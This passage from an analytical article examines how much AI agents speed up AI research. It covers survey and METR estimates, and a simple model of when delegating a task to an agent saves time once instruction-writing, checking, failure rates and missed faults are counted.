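The remaining term, $\sigma$, measures how easily extra code can make up for less of the other work. For example, a researcher who used to spend 40% of the time coding might now code eight times as fast. If code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions ($\sigma = 0$), total output rises 1.5-fold. It rises 1.8-fold with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 3.8-fold with $\sigma = 2$, where more code can replace a good deal of other work. METR doesn't know which value fits AI research, so it tests a range.

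Work done faster may also be less valuable. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (how long tasks take) and value (what respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable). An agent might build a chart in ten minutes that would have taken a person a day, but if nobody would have spent a day on it, the time saved overstates the benefit.

OpenAI's staff still seem to find agents valuable. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. But in interviews, researchers criticized agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI.

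Evidence on whole companies is mixed. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (range 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. A month earlier, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It reported that agents were automating some components of the work but that people remained involved.

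### What checking costs

*AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026) prefers METR's 80% horizons because it considers a 50% success rate on a six-hour task "essentially useless". That description of a 50% rate is right when tasks depend on one another, since three such tasks in a row would all succeed only one time in eight. For a single task, it depends on how long a person needs to check the result, and even a low success rate can save time when checking is quick.

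Suppose a task would take a person $H$ hours. Delegating it takes $d$ hours to write the instructions and $v$ hours to check the result, and if the agent fails, which happens with probability $1-p$, the person does the whole task after all. Delegation saves time on average if

$$d + v + (1-p)H < H \qquad\text{or}\qquad d + v < pH$$

At OpenAI's October success rate of 46%, delegating a three-hour task saves time on average only if giving instructions and checking the work take less than 83 minutes in total. For a six-hour task at 35%, the limit is 126 minutes. So a longer task can be worth delegating despite a lower chance of success, provided that checking time does not grow in proportion to the task's length.

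The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. At a success rate of 79%, as in monitoring, handing a three-hour job to an agent saves time if instructions and checks take a person less than two hours and 22 minutes. At 25%, as in serving code, the limit is 45 minutes. But monitoring can be hard to check, because a person may have to read most of the same logs to confirm an agent's report that nothing went wrong during a training run.

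The formula unrealistically assumes that failed work is useless and that checks catch every fault. Failed work is often partly usable. If a person can finish a failed three-hour task in one hour instead of starting again, the limit on time spent on instructions and checking rises from 83 minutes to almost two and a half hours. Missed faults lower the limit. If a person starts again after each failure they notice but misses one in five, and each missed failure causes ten hours of trouble later, the limit falls from 83 minutes to 37. For a long task whose errors spread into later work, careful checking may be worth more than another improvement in the agent.

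Running several agents at once still requires human attention, which people have to divide among the agents. In October, agents at OpenAI did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day. A researcher who spent eight hours supervising them could give about ten and a half minutes to each hour of their work. That may be plenty for a job that ends with a decisive test, but far too little for a new design that someone has to read and understand.

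Organizing work so that a person makes one well-informed decision can save that person time. In an example from Anthropic, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. The engineer could check the repair in much less time than it would have taken to find the fault.
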